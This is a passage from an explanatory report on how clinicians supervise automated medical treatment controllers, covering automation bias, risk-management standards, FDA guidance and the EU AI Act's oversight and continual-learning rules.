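In diabetes care, patients and families do most of the daily supervision, so concerns about deskilling can apply to them. Researchers interviewed 36 clinicians at English hospitals for *A qualitative study of clinician attitudes towards closed‐loop systems*. Those who worried about deskilling thought patients and families might forget how to manage without the device. Of the 27 clinicians who gave a view on their own future workload, 17 mentioned only negative effects and three mentioned only positive ones.

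Some expected that clinics would need less technical expertise. One physician thought closed-loop systems would simplify pump treatment so much that patients would depend less on access to specialist teams. The physician saw this as a benefit, and it could be a large one for patients who live far from a specialist clinic. But it could also mean that a patient whose device fails in an unusual way is seen by a clinician with little experience of insulin pumps.

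Diabetes clinics supervise treatment largely by reviewing records. One clinician estimated that staff spent "maybe 20 or 30 seconds" looking at a patient's glucose readings during an appointment, and worried that a closed-loop system would produce pages of output. Even when a controller records every dose, clinicians may still have a poor understanding of what happened because nobody has time to read the record. Adaptive brain stimulation could create the same problem, since clinicians also supervise it mainly by reviewing recordings.

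These interviews took place in 2017 and 2018, before closed-loop systems were part of mainstream care in England. Ten of the clinicians had worked extensively on trials, while six knew very little about the technology. Most of what they said was therefore prediction. But a dietitian who had worked on earlier trials recalled that participants became "a bit more lax" because they expected the system to correct their mistakes. This fits the definition of complacency, although it is one person's recollection and concerns patients, not clinicians.

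### Errors that nobody reports

Incident reports and recalls come from everyday use, but incident reports miss failures of supervision that nobody notices. For example, there will be no report if a controller gives a poor dose, nobody notices and the patient recovers.

Even when a patient is harmed, staff may not connect the harm with the controller. In the earlier example of the hidden bleed, the doctors would find a bleeding ulcer, which would explain the collapse in blood pressure. They might never look at the infusion history, and the hospital would record the collapse as a complication of the illness.

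Anyone who did examine the history would find that the controller had followed its formula correctly. There would be no defective part to replace and perhaps no reason for a recall. An investigator might conclude that the nurse should have paid more attention and file the case under human error, where a search for device malfunctions would miss it.

Reports also don't show how much the devices were used, so ten reports could come from 1,000 hours of use or from a million. A hospital that trains its staff to recognise a controller's mistakes may file more reports than one where nobody notices them, and so appear less safe.

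Goossen and colleagues found that trials of closed-loop ventilation seldom reported on adverse events, so a low count of incidents is weak evidence that clinicians are supervising these devices well.

Device logs could provide some of the information missing from reports. Botta and colleagues collected data on every breath, including whether each part of the controller was automatic, manual or frozen. Researchers could use such data to measure how long a controller stays frozen before anyone intervenes, without relying on staff to remember or report it.

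By a rough calculation from that study's published averages, an oxygen-related alarm lasted about 57 seconds with automation and 94 seconds without it. This gives no sign that staff left alarms sounding for longer with automation. However, an alarm can also stop because the ventilator or the patient corrects the problem, so the shorter duration does not prove that staff responded faster.

### From fixed rules to learned ones

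Some of these findings should carry over to learned controllers. Staff make fewer manual changes because the device acts without them, which would be true whether people wrote its rule or software learned it from data. A learned controller would also give clinicians less practice and more time for other tasks, and it would make many small changes that they could not check one by one.

The safety results are much harder to apply to learned controllers. Nagata and colleagues could explain why their controller kept one patient too deeply sedated, because they knew it had reached a minimum they had set. If a learned controller oversedated a patient, its developers might not be able to tell which training data caused the problem or which other patients it would affect.

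Experience with fixed rules may also make supervision look easier than it would be with a controller that keeps learning. The staff in the study by Botta and colleagues had time to learn how the automated mode behaved, but a continually learning controller could change its behavior while staff were still getting used to it.

A controller that keeps learning would be difficult to test in the same way. ACTiVE enrolled patients for nearly five years. If the ventilator had been learning throughout, it would have treated patients under different rules in 2025 than in 2020, and the trial's average result might not apply to the version available to hospitals at the end.

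## How do engineers manage the risk of misplaced reliance?

A manufacturer has to consider over-reliance before its controller treats its first patient, when there are no incident reports to learn from. The usual method is ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, which covers both engineered formulas and learned rules. As ISO (2026) summarises the process in the final draft of a guide to machine learning, the manufacturer identifies hazards, estimates and evaluates the risks, controls those that need it, judges the overall risk that remains, and keeps monitoring the device in use.

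This standard defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A manufacturer therefore has to work out how over-reliance would hurt a patient, and how often.

### Over-reliance at each step

Trusting a controller too much does no harm while the controller is right, so engineers have to describe over-reliance together with something else that goes wrong. NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), a review from a testing and certification organisation, describes a table in the finished guide that links each hazard to a sequence of events, a hazardous situation, a harm and possible controls. Overtrust is one of the entries. The hidden bleed from the earlier example might look like this in the same format:

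| Entry | Hidden bleed |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Overtrust in a controller that holds blood pressure steady |
| Sequence of events | An ulcer bleeds, the controller raises the dose, and the nurse sees a normal pressure and does not check the dose |
| Hazardous situation | The patient bleeds for five hours without a diagnosis |
| Harm | Organ damage or death |
| Possible controls | A dose limit, an alarm for a rising dose, training |

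Severity is easier to estimate than probability, because an undiagnosed bleed can kill. The probability of harm depends on how often patients on the controller bleed, how often the nurse fails to notice the rising dose, and how often the delay causes harm, and the manufacturer has to estimate all three. It then compares the risk with acceptability criteria it set beforehand.

If the risk is too high, engineers add controls and estimate the risk again. They also check whether the controls create new risks. For example, an extra alarm might reveal a bleed but make staff more likely to ignore other alarms.

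The manufacturer must then show that the device's benefits outweigh all the remaining risk. Over-reliance complicates this comparison, because a controller saves nursing time partly by letting the nurse watch the patient less closely.

For monitoring devices in use, the FDA recommends that manufacturers consider logging mode switches, clinicians' interventions and user inputs. Such a log would not show how often a nurse looked at the screen and wrongly concluded that all was well.

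### Why the probability is hard to estimate

Engineers often estimate the chance of an accident by multiplying the chance that a part fails by the chance that its safeguard fails too. This works if the second number stays the same when the first one changes. When the safeguard is a nurse monitoring a controller, the second number changes because she learns from experience how often the controller goes wrong and adjusts how often she checks it.

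Suppose that a controller develops a fault once in 200 shifts and the nurse misses one fault in five. Engineers then make the controller more reliable:

| Controller | Faults | Share the nurse misses | Missed faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 in 200 shifts | 20% | 1 in 1,000 shifts |
| Twice as reliable, same vigilance | 1 in 400 shifts | 20% | 1 in 2,000 shifts |
| Twice as reliable, less vigilance | 1 in 400 shifts | 50% | 1 in 800 shifts |
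| Ten times as reliable, very little vigilance | 1 in 2,000 shifts | 80% | 1 in 2,500 shifts |

In the third row, the better controller leads to more missed faults than the original. In the last row, patients are safer than at the start, but making the controller ten times as reliable has cut missed faults by a factor of only 2.5. The percentages are invented, and the trials of treatment controllers did not measure the real ones.

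Measuring how often nurses catch rare faults would be difficult. With one fault in 2,000 shifts, a hospital would need about 60,000 shifts to observe 30 faults. Researchers can plant faults in a simulator instead, but a nurse who meets one every hour will start looking for them, and the manufacturer won't learn how vigilant she would be with a device that rarely fails.

The FDA accepts that users' behaviour is hard to predict and that some errors may appear only in realistic use. It therefore recommends that clinical studies record what users do when faults occur and when the controller enters fallback mode.

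A cautious manufacturer could also repeat the calculation assuming the nurse misses every fault. If the risk is still acceptable, the manufacturer does not need to know her true miss rate. If it isn't, the difference between the two results shows how much the device's safety depends on her.

### Standards for closed-loop controllers

The FDA guidance draws heavily on IEC 60601-1-10, an International Electrotechnical Commission standard for devices that automatically control something in a patient's body. Manufacturers of a noradrenaline controller who follow the standard would describe how blood pressure responds to the drug, how much this varies between patients, and what could disturb it. They would also define the fallback mode and specify how well the loop should perform, including how long the pressure may take to settle, how far it may overshoot and how far from the target it may remain.

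The controller in the hidden bleed would probably have met such specifications for the first five hours.

The FDA guidance groups the causes of hazards by whether they come from the patient, the device or its use. An ulcer that starts bleeding is a patient cause, a blocked catheter is a device cause, and misplaced trust in a steady reading is a use cause. The FDA also asks manufacturers to consider how the user's role changes from active to passive.

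Under the guidance, a device should meet entrance criteria before automatic control starts, meaning that it has enough information about the patient. A noradrenaline controller might require a working arterial signal, the current infusion rate and a doctor's confirmation that bleeding is not causing the low blood pressure. Exit criteria cover the information the device gives the user when automatic control ends. In the earlier example of the catheter that blocks at 18:00, the screen could show that the infusion rate had risen from 0.05 to 0.25 in four hours.

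A fallback plan also has to allow for the time a person needs to take over. If the pressure could become dangerous four minutes after the controller stops adjusting the dose, but a nurse with two patients may take six minutes to arrive and take over, the plan is inadequate even if she does everything right.

In its guidance on the autonomous insulin pump, the University of York breaks this problem into four questions: when the pump should hand over, to whom, what information it should pass on, and how.

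### Guidance for learned devices

In its guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe how they trained a learned controller and whether the patients in the training data resemble those it is meant to treat, but it leaves more specific advice on machine learning to discussions with manufacturers. The international guide, which ISO (2026) published in June as ISO/TS 24971-2:2026, covers machine learning in more detail but does not apply to devices that use large language models or other generative AI.

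The guide applies ISO 14971 to machine learning without adding a new process. According to BSI, the British standards body, it covers bias, explainability, autonomy, retraining, continuous learning and model drift (changes in a model's performance over time). NSF says manufacturers should now define in advance what triggers retraining and when they will return to an earlier version. The guide also includes a six-level scale of autonomy, from manual support to full autonomy with continuous learning.

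ISO's final draft recommends that the team for this work include software specialists, people who know the clinical workflow, and people trained in usability engineering, who understand how explanations can affect the way clinicians interpret the output. This is sensible, since a software engineer may not know that the nurse responsible for the pump is also caring for another patient.

The draft from ISO (2025) described devices that could carry out a treatment without direct user action, "but only with human oversight". The 2026 draft removed this condition and called human oversight critical for safe use. Neither draft specified how quickly the overseer should notice an error or how often she may miss one.

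NSF similarly criticises the guide for naming many risks but rarely explaining how to measure them. A manufacturer that lists overtrust as a hazard will probably still need its own way to estimate the nurse's miss rate.

### The AI Clinician's four hazards

The AI Clinician, the sepsis program mentioned earlier, learned from hospital records to recommend doses of fluid and vasopressor, but it does not administer them. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) analysed its safety on past records, without using it on patients.

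They followed a method called AMLAS, which helps developers build a safety case for a machine-learning component. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. AMLAS links the hazards to patients with requirements that the software has to meet. From expert opinion and published research, Festor's team defined four hazards, covering too much and too little of each treatment, and checked them against 984,269 data points:

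| Hazard | Data points where it could arise | Share where clinicians did it |
|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure, but no vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| High blood pressure, but the maximum vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Low blood pressure and signs of low blood volume, but no fluid | 661 | 53.8% |
| Normal blood pressure and signs of excess fluid, but the maximum fluid dose | 9,409 | 37.4% |

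The original program chose unsafe doses significantly less often than clinicians did for every hazard except the third, where the difference was not significant. Few data points met the conditions for that hazard.

Festor and colleagues then changed the reward. The original program earned a reward if a patient was alive after 90 days and a penalty if the patient had died. The new version also lost 30 points for each unsafe decision, an amount that the researchers chose by trial and error. They retrained the program and counted unsafe decisions again:

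| Who chose the dose | Unsafe decisions | Change from clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 | |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | about 6% fewer |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | 12% fewer |

Retraining removed 1,150 of the original program's unsafe choices, a little under 6%. The retrained program still made nearly 19,000 choices that its developers had defined as unsafe. A penalty in the reward makes the program less likely to choose a dose but does not prevent it from doing so.

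This was also a fairly easy test of the method, because Festor and colleagues counted the hazards they had just trained the program to avoid, and counted them in the training data. They acknowledge that many other hazards remain, such as giving rapid fluid infusions to patients with heart failure. The program's long-term reward, estimated from the records, fell from 99.5 to 90 after retraining, compared with 0 for clinicians. The new penalties would lower that score anyway, so the fall is weak evidence that patients would do worse.

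Some "unsafe" decisions by clinicians may have been right. Patients whose low blood pressure was left untreated tended to be less ill otherwise, and their clinicians may have tolerated it on purpose. Doctors may also deliberately raise the blood pressure of a patient with a certain kind of brain haemorrhage.

All four hazards concern the dose. None concerns a doctor accepting a bad recommendation, which is how a bad dose from a program that only advises reaches the patient. The team said the program needed further assessment with bedside clinicians, and Festor later led the Imperial simulation that tested physicians with unsafe advice.

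### Which controls come first?

ISO 14971 ranks safe design first, protective measures second, and information and training last. For over-reliance, this order runs from the controls that depend least on someone paying attention to those that depend most. The three controls below would each work differently in the hidden bleed case, where the infusion began at 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute at 14:00 and reached its ceiling of 0.30 at about 19:05.

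| Control | Effect in the hidden bleed | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The controller cannot go more than 0.10 above its starting rate without approval | The dose stops rising at 15:55 | A well-chosen limit |
| An alarm sounds when the rate has doubled | The alarm sounds at 14:55 | Someone who hears it and asks why |
| Training includes a simulated hidden bleed | The nurse may notice the rising rate at any time | Her memory, and time to look |

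#### Dose limits and independent monitors

The dose limit takes priority over the alarm, even though the alarm would sound an hour earlier, because the dose keeps rising if nobody responds to the alarm. The limit holds whether or not anyone is watching. Once the controller can no longer compensate for the bleed, the patient's blood pressure falls and the ordinary low-pressure alarm sounds. Someone still has to find the bleed, but the patient's monitor now shows a sign of it.

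The FDA suggests limits on things such as the dose, how fast it changes, and the total delivered, counting any drug the body has not yet responded to. The limit on the total guards against overshoot when a treatment acts slowly.

Limits can also do harm. A patient whose infection is getting worse may need a rate of 0.20, and her blood pressure will stay low until someone approves it. If these requests are frequent, staff may approve them without examining the patient. HSSIB's *Procurement, usability and adoption of ‘smart’ infusion pumps*, a report from England's health safety investigators, makes the general point that pumps designed to prevent wrong doses can introduce new risks.

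An upper limit does not protect patients who are getting too little treatment, and undertreatment accounted for more than two-thirds of clinicians' unsafe decisions in the AI Clinician analysis. But a limit could reliably prevent one of the four hazards. If the program controlled a pump, a fixed rule could block every maximum vasopressor dose when blood pressure was high, which the 30-point penalty could not guarantee. Doctors would need a way to override the rule for patients who require high blood pressure.

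An independent monitor checks the controller using separate information. For example, a cuff on the patient's arm could measure her pressure every 15 minutes, and the controller could enter fallback mode if the cuff and the arterial catheter disagreed. This would catch a faulty arterial signal even if no one looked at the screen. It would not catch the hidden bleed, because the pressure really is 63. A monitor for that hazard would have to track the dose or the patient's blood volume.

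#### Displays and alarms

Displays and alarms come second because they work only if a person responds. Their advantage is that they leave the decision to someone who can examine the patient. A doubled rate might mean a bleed, a worsening infection or a kinked drug line, and a nurse can often tell which.

The alarm's threshold is a compromise between needless alarms and missed warnings. If a patient's dose rose from 0.01 to 0.02, the doubling alarm would sound even though little had changed. Engineers could make it sound only above 0.05, but it would then miss the start of some bleeds. The FDA recommends that manufacturers evaluate any alert they count as a risk control as part of the whole alarm system. This makes sense because an alarm that works well alone may fail on a ward where dozens of others are sounding.

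#### Training that includes failures

The FDA suggests that trainees may need to experience complacency, automation bias, loss of situational awareness and failed alarms. For example, an instructor could let a nurse supervise a simulated patient for an hour, start a slow bleed while she is busy with another task, and then show her when the dose began to rise. She would probably remember this better than a warning in a manual.

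Training ranks last because it has to work for every new staff member and on every shift, and people forget what they do not practise. In the Pakistani trial, AI errors misled physicians even after training. But nurses still need training to take over by hand when a catheter blocks, because limits and alarms cannot do that for them.

### Can a manufacturer rely on the clinician?

Clinician supervision is a weaker control than it appears, because relying on the controller makes clinicians less vigilant and less practised. Even in the Imperial simulation, physicians would have let about one in six unsafe doses go ahead. Manufacturers may be tempted to list supervision against every hazard they have not controlled in some other way, because it is easy to add and seems to cover any possible failure.

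Under the FDA guidance, if the instructions tell a user to recognise a developing danger and intervene, the manufacturer should provide test results showing that this adequately controls the risk. Testers can connect the real device to a computer model of a patient, so that a nurse can supervise it without endangering anyone. They should give the nurse only the training that real users will get.

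Such tests give fairly weak evidence unless they are large. Each nurse can be fully surprised only once, because she will expect trouble afterwards. If 30 nurses each face one hidden bleed and all notice it, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%.

In a safety case, the manufacturer would have to state exactly what it claims the nurse will do, for example that a nurse with two patients will notice a doubled infusion rate within 15 minutes. Reviewers could then ask for the evidence. Besides AMLAS, researchers at York have developed SACE, a method for building a safety case for a whole autonomous system in its environment.

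Developers often neglect the people who work with the technology. In *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025) reviewed 22 projects from York's own research programme, in fields from healthcare to mining. They found that only one, on AI for an ambulance service, had used a method to study the wider work system, meaning the people, tasks, equipment and organisation around the technology. Their count may be a little strict, because they describe the programme's medication project, which produced the guidance on the insulin pump, as focusing on the clinical system rather than the technology.

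One reply is that clinicians catch errors that no designer foresaw. Dose limits and alarms protect only against hazards that someone has thought of, and Festor and colleagues could define only four of many. In one of the University of York's examples, a nurse realises that her patient will probably need insulin, which nobody has prescribed, and goes to find the doctor. The pump cannot start without an order, so a limit on its dose would not help. York's patient with sepsis needs tighter control of blood sugar than usual. An independent monitor set to the usual range would miss the pump's mistake, but a clinician who knew the patient might notice it.

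These examples are hypothetical, but the reply does support keeping a capable clinician in charge, with a clear display, a manual override and enough time to use them. It doesn't justify leaving known hazards for the clinician to catch. Engineers already know that an arterial trace can go flat, so the controller should detect this itself, leaving the clinician free to watch for problems they have not anticipated.

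A nurse's discoveries can also improve the device. For example, she might find a bleed because she noticed that the infusion rate had been climbing all afternoon. If the hospital reports it, the manufacturer can add the hazard to its list and design an alarm for it, so that the next nurse doesn't have to spot the pattern herself.

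## What do regulators require of oversight and of controllers that change?

In the European Union, two binding laws can apply to a treatment controller. The Medical Device Regulation has governed devices since 2021, and the AI Act of 2024 adds duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk, but those duties do not apply to medical devices until August 2028. In the United States, a statute lets the FDA authorise some future changes to a device in advance. Most of the American detail is in guidance, which does not bind manufacturers.

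### Which controllers does the AI Act cover?

AI is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess the device before sale. Treatment controllers will nearly always need that assessment because the Medical Device Regulation lists closed-loop systems in its highest risk class.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, amended the AI Act's definition of a safety component. The definition excludes AI that only serves non-safety aspects of automation or convenience, but includes AI whose failure would endanger health. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that realistic failure modes can make a product high-risk, whatever its stated purpose. For example, a manufacturer could not avoid the Act by describing a dosing rule as a convenience for nurses.

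It is harder to say whether a controller counts as AI. The Act covers systems that infer how to produce an output, and its preamble excludes those that only follow rules written by people. The Act would cover a learned controller but probably not the noradrenaline formula in the earlier examples. Expert systems are less clear, since the Omnibus lists them among AI technologies for assessors.

Most of the controllers in the trials described earlier may therefore be subject only to device law. The Act's oversight rules would mainly affect learned controllers, which are still rare in routine care.

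### What must the manufacturer build?

The Act calls the manufacturer the provider and the hospital the deployer. Article 14 (current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*) requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and it lists five things the overseer must be able to do. It has no rules specific to drug pumps, so the right-hand column below is only one interpretation of it.

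| The overseer must be able to | With a learned noradrenaline controller |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and notice anomalies | The nurse knows that it cannot recognise a bleed, and can see how the dose has changed |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Training and the display remind her that a steady pressure can hide a rising dose |
| Interpret the output correctly | She can tell a stable patient from a controller that has reached its ceiling |
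| Decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output | She can change the rate without the controller overwriting it |
| Interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state | The stop control leaves the patient on a sensible dose |

Providers can build these measures into the device or specify them for the hospital to carry out. The measures must match the device's risks, autonomy and setting, but they apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves providers a lot of discretion. This flexibility is probably unavoidable, since requiring a human veto over every action would ban implanted defibrillators.

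The passage on automation bias applies "in particular" to systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions. It still covers treatment controllers, but its emphasis is on decision support. If a manufacturer copied a typical decision-support warning, such as "check each recommendation before accepting it", the nurse could not follow it.

### What does it mean to stop a controller that acts every few seconds?

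Article 14 mentions a "stop" button or a similar procedure. Nobody can review each dose from a controller that acts every two seconds, as the one tested on dogs did, so a person can only interrupt the whole process after the controller has given some doses.

The harm done before then depends on how fast the controller can change the dose, and for a fast controller, a stop button is of little use without a built-in limit on the change. Suppose a sensor fault makes a controller raise the noradrenaline rate by 0.001 micrograms per kilogram per minute every two seconds. If a nurse presses the button after 90 seconds, the controller will have made 45 increases, and the rate will be up by 0.045. If she takes six minutes, it will have made 180 increases, and the rate will be up by 0.18. A limit of 0.10 above the starting rate would end the rise after 3 minutes and 20 seconds, even if nobody pressed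 the button.

The "safe state" is also harder to define for a drug pump than for a machine that can simply switch off.

| What the pump does when stopped | When this helps | When this harms |
|---|---|---|
| Stops the infusion | The pressure is dangerously high | The patient depends on the drug, and her pressure collapses within minutes |
| Holds the last rate | The controller was dosing correctly | A fault had already raised the rate too far |
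| Returns to the last rate a clinician set | The controller had raised the rate by mistake | The patient's illness has worsened and she needs the higher rate |

No single choice is safe in every case, and the Act leaves the provider to decide. A nurse may also have to stop the controller before she knows what is wrong. One solution would be to hold the rate briefly, sound an alarm, and show her both the controller's last rate and the last rate a clinician set.

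The right to "reverse" an output is also limited by what is physically possible. A nurse can turn down a noradrenaline infusion and see the effect within minutes, but she cannot remove insulin that is already under the patient's skin.

### What must the hospital do?

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out separate duties for hospitals. They must follow the manufacturer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the device and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger patients, they must tell the manufacturer and the authorities and suspend its use. They must report serious incidents immediately.

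Suspending a controller requires staff who can still do its work by hand. A hospital that has relied on controllers for years might have to switch 20 patients to manual dosing in one day, with nurses who are out of practice.

The article does not limit how many patients one nurse may supervise, and it preserves the hospital's freedom to organise its own resources. A regulator could argue that a nurse with too many patients lacks the "necessary support", but could not cite a specific limit. The Omnibus also weakened a general duty on AI literacy. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

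People who use a device in a personal, non-professional activity are not deployers under the Act. Someone who wears an automated insulin pump at home therefore has no duty to oversee it competently, and it would be unreasonable to impose one. But this means that oversight of the most widely used kind of treatment controller depends mostly on its design and instructions.

### Awareness without a measure of success

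Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise the duty in Article 14 to make people aware of automation bias. To their knowledge, the article is the first EU provision to name a cognitive bias explicitly, but it gives no way to show that a provider has reduced the bias. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat it as a duty to notify, which a paragraph in the manual might satisfy.

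Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that the duty should not fall on the provider alone. The provider controls the display and the instructions, but the hospital controls workload, training and the working environment, which also contribute to automation bias. Article 26 does not mention automation bias, but they think its requirements for training and support should be read together with Article 14, so that hospitals would have to address the causes they control. This reading is plausible but does not bind the courts.

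Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so they argue that a provider should have to show that its measures work. Someone would then have to prove a failure. In the hidden bleed example, a nurse overlooked a rising dose for five hours. She might have trusted the controller too much, but she might also have been dealing with an emergency in the next bed. One missed error rarely establishes bias, and re-enacting the shift many times to find out would be very expensive.

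Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could check the time stamps of oversight decisions for signs of inattention. This would work better for decision support than for controllers. Time stamps would show that a doctor accepted 50 recommendations in two seconds each, but when a nurse lets a controller run for three hours without intervening, there is no record of whether she was watching.

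The weak wording may be sensible because psychologists do not fully understand what causes automation bias or how to remedy it, and a detailed rule could lock in measures that turn out not to work. A strict duty to reduce the bias could also encourage clinicians to overcorrect, which can harm patients. In the Imperial simulation, physicians already wanted to stop 29% of the safe doses.

Laux and Ruschemeier propose addressing the uncertainty with technical standards that refer to the current state of research. They suggest testing each oversight arrangement could be the gold standard, but doubt that legislators will require it for every high-risk system. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a similar range of options, from simple checklists to costly trials of whether oversight works.

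The expensive end of that range is easier to justify for treatment controllers. Manufacturers of devices in the highest risk class already have to produce clinical evidence, and adding a simulated bleed to a usability test would cost little by comparison. The test would measure how many nurses missed the bleed, while a checklist would only confirm that the manual mentions automation bias.

### When a controller learns from its own doses

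The European Commission's *Article 15*, the part of the Act that covers accuracy and robustness, requires systems that continue to learn in use to eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs. The Act calls this a feedback loop. It differs from the closed loop of dose and measurement in every treatment controller because here the controller's past doses become the data from which it learns its next rule.

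Suppose a continually learning controller starts with records of 1,000 similar patients, half of whom received a high dose. As with the sepsis records described earlier, the high dose looks worse only because the sickest patients received it. The controller learns to give it to 10% of the next 1,000 patients, and later to 1%.

| Records used | Patients on the high dose | Patients on the low dose |
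|---|---|---|
| Before the controller | 500 | 500 |
| After one update | 100 | 900 |
| After two updates | 10 | 990 |

The original mistake becomes harder to correct each time, because the controller collects less evidence about the dose it has stopped giving. A manufacturer could reduce the risk by keeping the older records in the training data, although they also contain the original bias. It could also have clinicians independently review a sample of doses.

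Supervisors' decisions can affect what the software learns. If it counts a dose that nobody overrides as a good dose, a complacent nurse will reinforce its mistakes.

The rule on feedback loops applies to systems that "continue to learn" after sale. It is less clear whether it covers a frozen controller that the manufacturer retrains every year on records from hospitals using it, even though the same loop could develop.

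Article 15 also requires consistent performance throughout a system's life, and the instructions must declare its accuracy. Both requirements are awkward to apply to a controller that keeps learning, because its declared accuracy may be out of date within weeks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) interprets robustness as resilience against disruptions to performance, but a learning controller can also get worse without any disruption.

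### Which dates hold for medical devices?

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties for AI in medical devices to 2 August 2028. The industry federation FEDIL gives the original deadline as 2 August 2027, while the trade body MedTech Europe counts the delay from 2026, the Act's general starting date.

| Measure | Legal status in October 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|
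| Medical Device Regulation | Binding and in application | Since 2021 |
| Commission guidelines on combining the two laws | Guidance, not yet due | By 1 August 2027 |
| Commission acts limiting duplicate duties | Binding once in force, not yet due | By 2 August 2027 |
| Articles 14, 15 and 26 for AI in medical devices | Binding, not yet in application | From 2 August 2028 |
| Removal of medical devices from most of the AI Act | Proposal from December 2025 | None |

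Once the AI Act's requirements apply, the organisation that assesses the device under the Medical Device Regulation will check them in the same procedure, so manufacturers will not need two separate approvals. Manufacturers can also include AI risks in their existing risk management.

The Commission can also limit specific duties, including those in Articles 14 and 15, where device law protects people at least as well. Manufacturers might argue that the Medical Device Regulation already covers oversight because it requires them to reduce the risk of use errors. But the regulation does not name automation bias, and the argument would be weak unless assessors in practice demanded evidence about over-reliance.

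The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would make a larger change by revising the device rules and the AI Act's list of product laws. According to LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025), medical devices would move to Section B of that list, where most of the Act does not apply directly. The Omnibus made this move only for machinery. It required the Commission to write the Act's design requirements into machinery law, but not the deployer's duties in Article 26. If legislators did the same for medical devices, hospitals could lose their explicit duty to assign trained and supported overseers.

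A manufacturer that lawfully sells the first unit of a controller before 2 August 2028 can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design. This could give the manufacturer a reason to put off an improvement, such as a better display of the dose trend, because a significant change would make the whole Act apply. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, which could matter for public hospitals if they count as authorities.

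### How the United States authorises changes in advance

In the United States, manufacturers usually need a new submission before they make a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2022, lets them make changes without another submission if the changes are in a predetermined change control plan that the FDA has authorised along with the device. The device must also be safe and effective without those changes.

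The FDA's guidance on these plans for AI devices, which it finalised in December 2024, recommends three parts:

- a description of the planned modifications
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each modification
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, including how the changes might interact

Manufacturers can propose another approach if it satisfies the statute. But once the FDA has authorised a plan, the ordinary rules apply to changes that depart from it.

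This guidance fills part of a gap left by the FDA's 2023 closed-loop guidance, which offers no specific recommendations on machine learning and refers manufacturers to the agency's Q-Submission programme for feedback before they apply. In January 2025, the agency also published draft guidance on the design, testing and monitoring of AI devices in general. Neither this draft nor the guidance described above was written specifically for closed-loop controllers, so the manufacturer of a learned noradrenaline controller would have to combine separate advice on closed loops and machine learning.

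### One update, from proposal to notice

Suppose the FDA has authorised a learned controller for noradrenaline with a frozen dosing rule. Its change control plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the rule once a year on new records from adult intensive care, but not to raise the dose ceiling, add a new kind of measurement or extend use to children.

After a year, the manufacturer retrains the rule and tests it on 2,000 simulated patients. The plan requires the new version to do at least as well as the old one on every measure.

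| Measure | Current version | First candidate | Second candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time within 5 mmHg of target | 88% | 92% | 91% |
| The same, in patients over 80 | 86% | 83% | 87% |
| Time more than 10 mmHg above target | 2.0% | 1.4% | 1.5% |

The first candidate is better on average but worse for patients over 80, so the manufacturer records the failure and does not release that candidate. It then adds more data from older patients and retrains. The second candidate passes, and the manufacturer documents the results in its quality system, updates the instructions and releases the new version. The FDA does not review this version before release because it has already reviewed the testing method.

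Hospitals then receive a notice. A useful one might read: "When pressure falls by 8 mmHg, the first dose increase is now about 0.03 instead of 0.05. A doubled infusion rate may appear later in a bleed than before." With this information, the nurse could adjust what she looks for. A notice that read only "improved pressure control" would be accurate, but she would keep judging the dose by how the old version dosed.

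None of the three measures would have revealed this problem, since they all concern blood pressure. The new version could pass every test while making a bleed harder for the nurse to notice. The manufacturer could prevent this by adding a test with nurses to the protocol, and the FDA could ask for one when it reviews the plan.

If the manufacturer later wanted to treat children, it would need a new submission, however well the controller performed in simulations.

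### Can a plan cover continual learning?

The FDA's guidance allows for changes that software makes automatically and for versions that differ between sites, so a plan could in principle cover some continual learning. But the changes must be specific enough for the manufacturer to test, and a controller that changed its rule after every patient without testing the new rule would not meet that requirement. The software would have to test each new rule against fixed criteria and keep the old one if the new one failed.

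Local learning makes such tests weak. Suppose each hospital's controller learns separately and tests an update on its last 40 patients. If the update would seriously harm one patient in 100, there is a 67% chance that it would seriously harm none of the 40 and would pass. Pooling patients from many hospitals would make the test stronger, but the controller would then learn much less from local conditions.

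Similarly, under Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, changes to a continually learning system do not count as a substantial modification if the provider defined them in advance and they were part of the first assessment. But the Medical Device Regulation has its own rules on approving changes, so a plan that satisfies the AI Act may not satisfy them.

Great Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Treatment controllers there come under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, whether or not they use AI. In 2023 the British regulator, the MHRA, joined the FDA and Health Canada in publishing principles for predetermined change control plans. The principles recommend keeping planned changes focused and bounded, but they are guidance and do not give manufacturers the statutory exemption that American law provides.

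## What ethical questions remain once the risks are managed?

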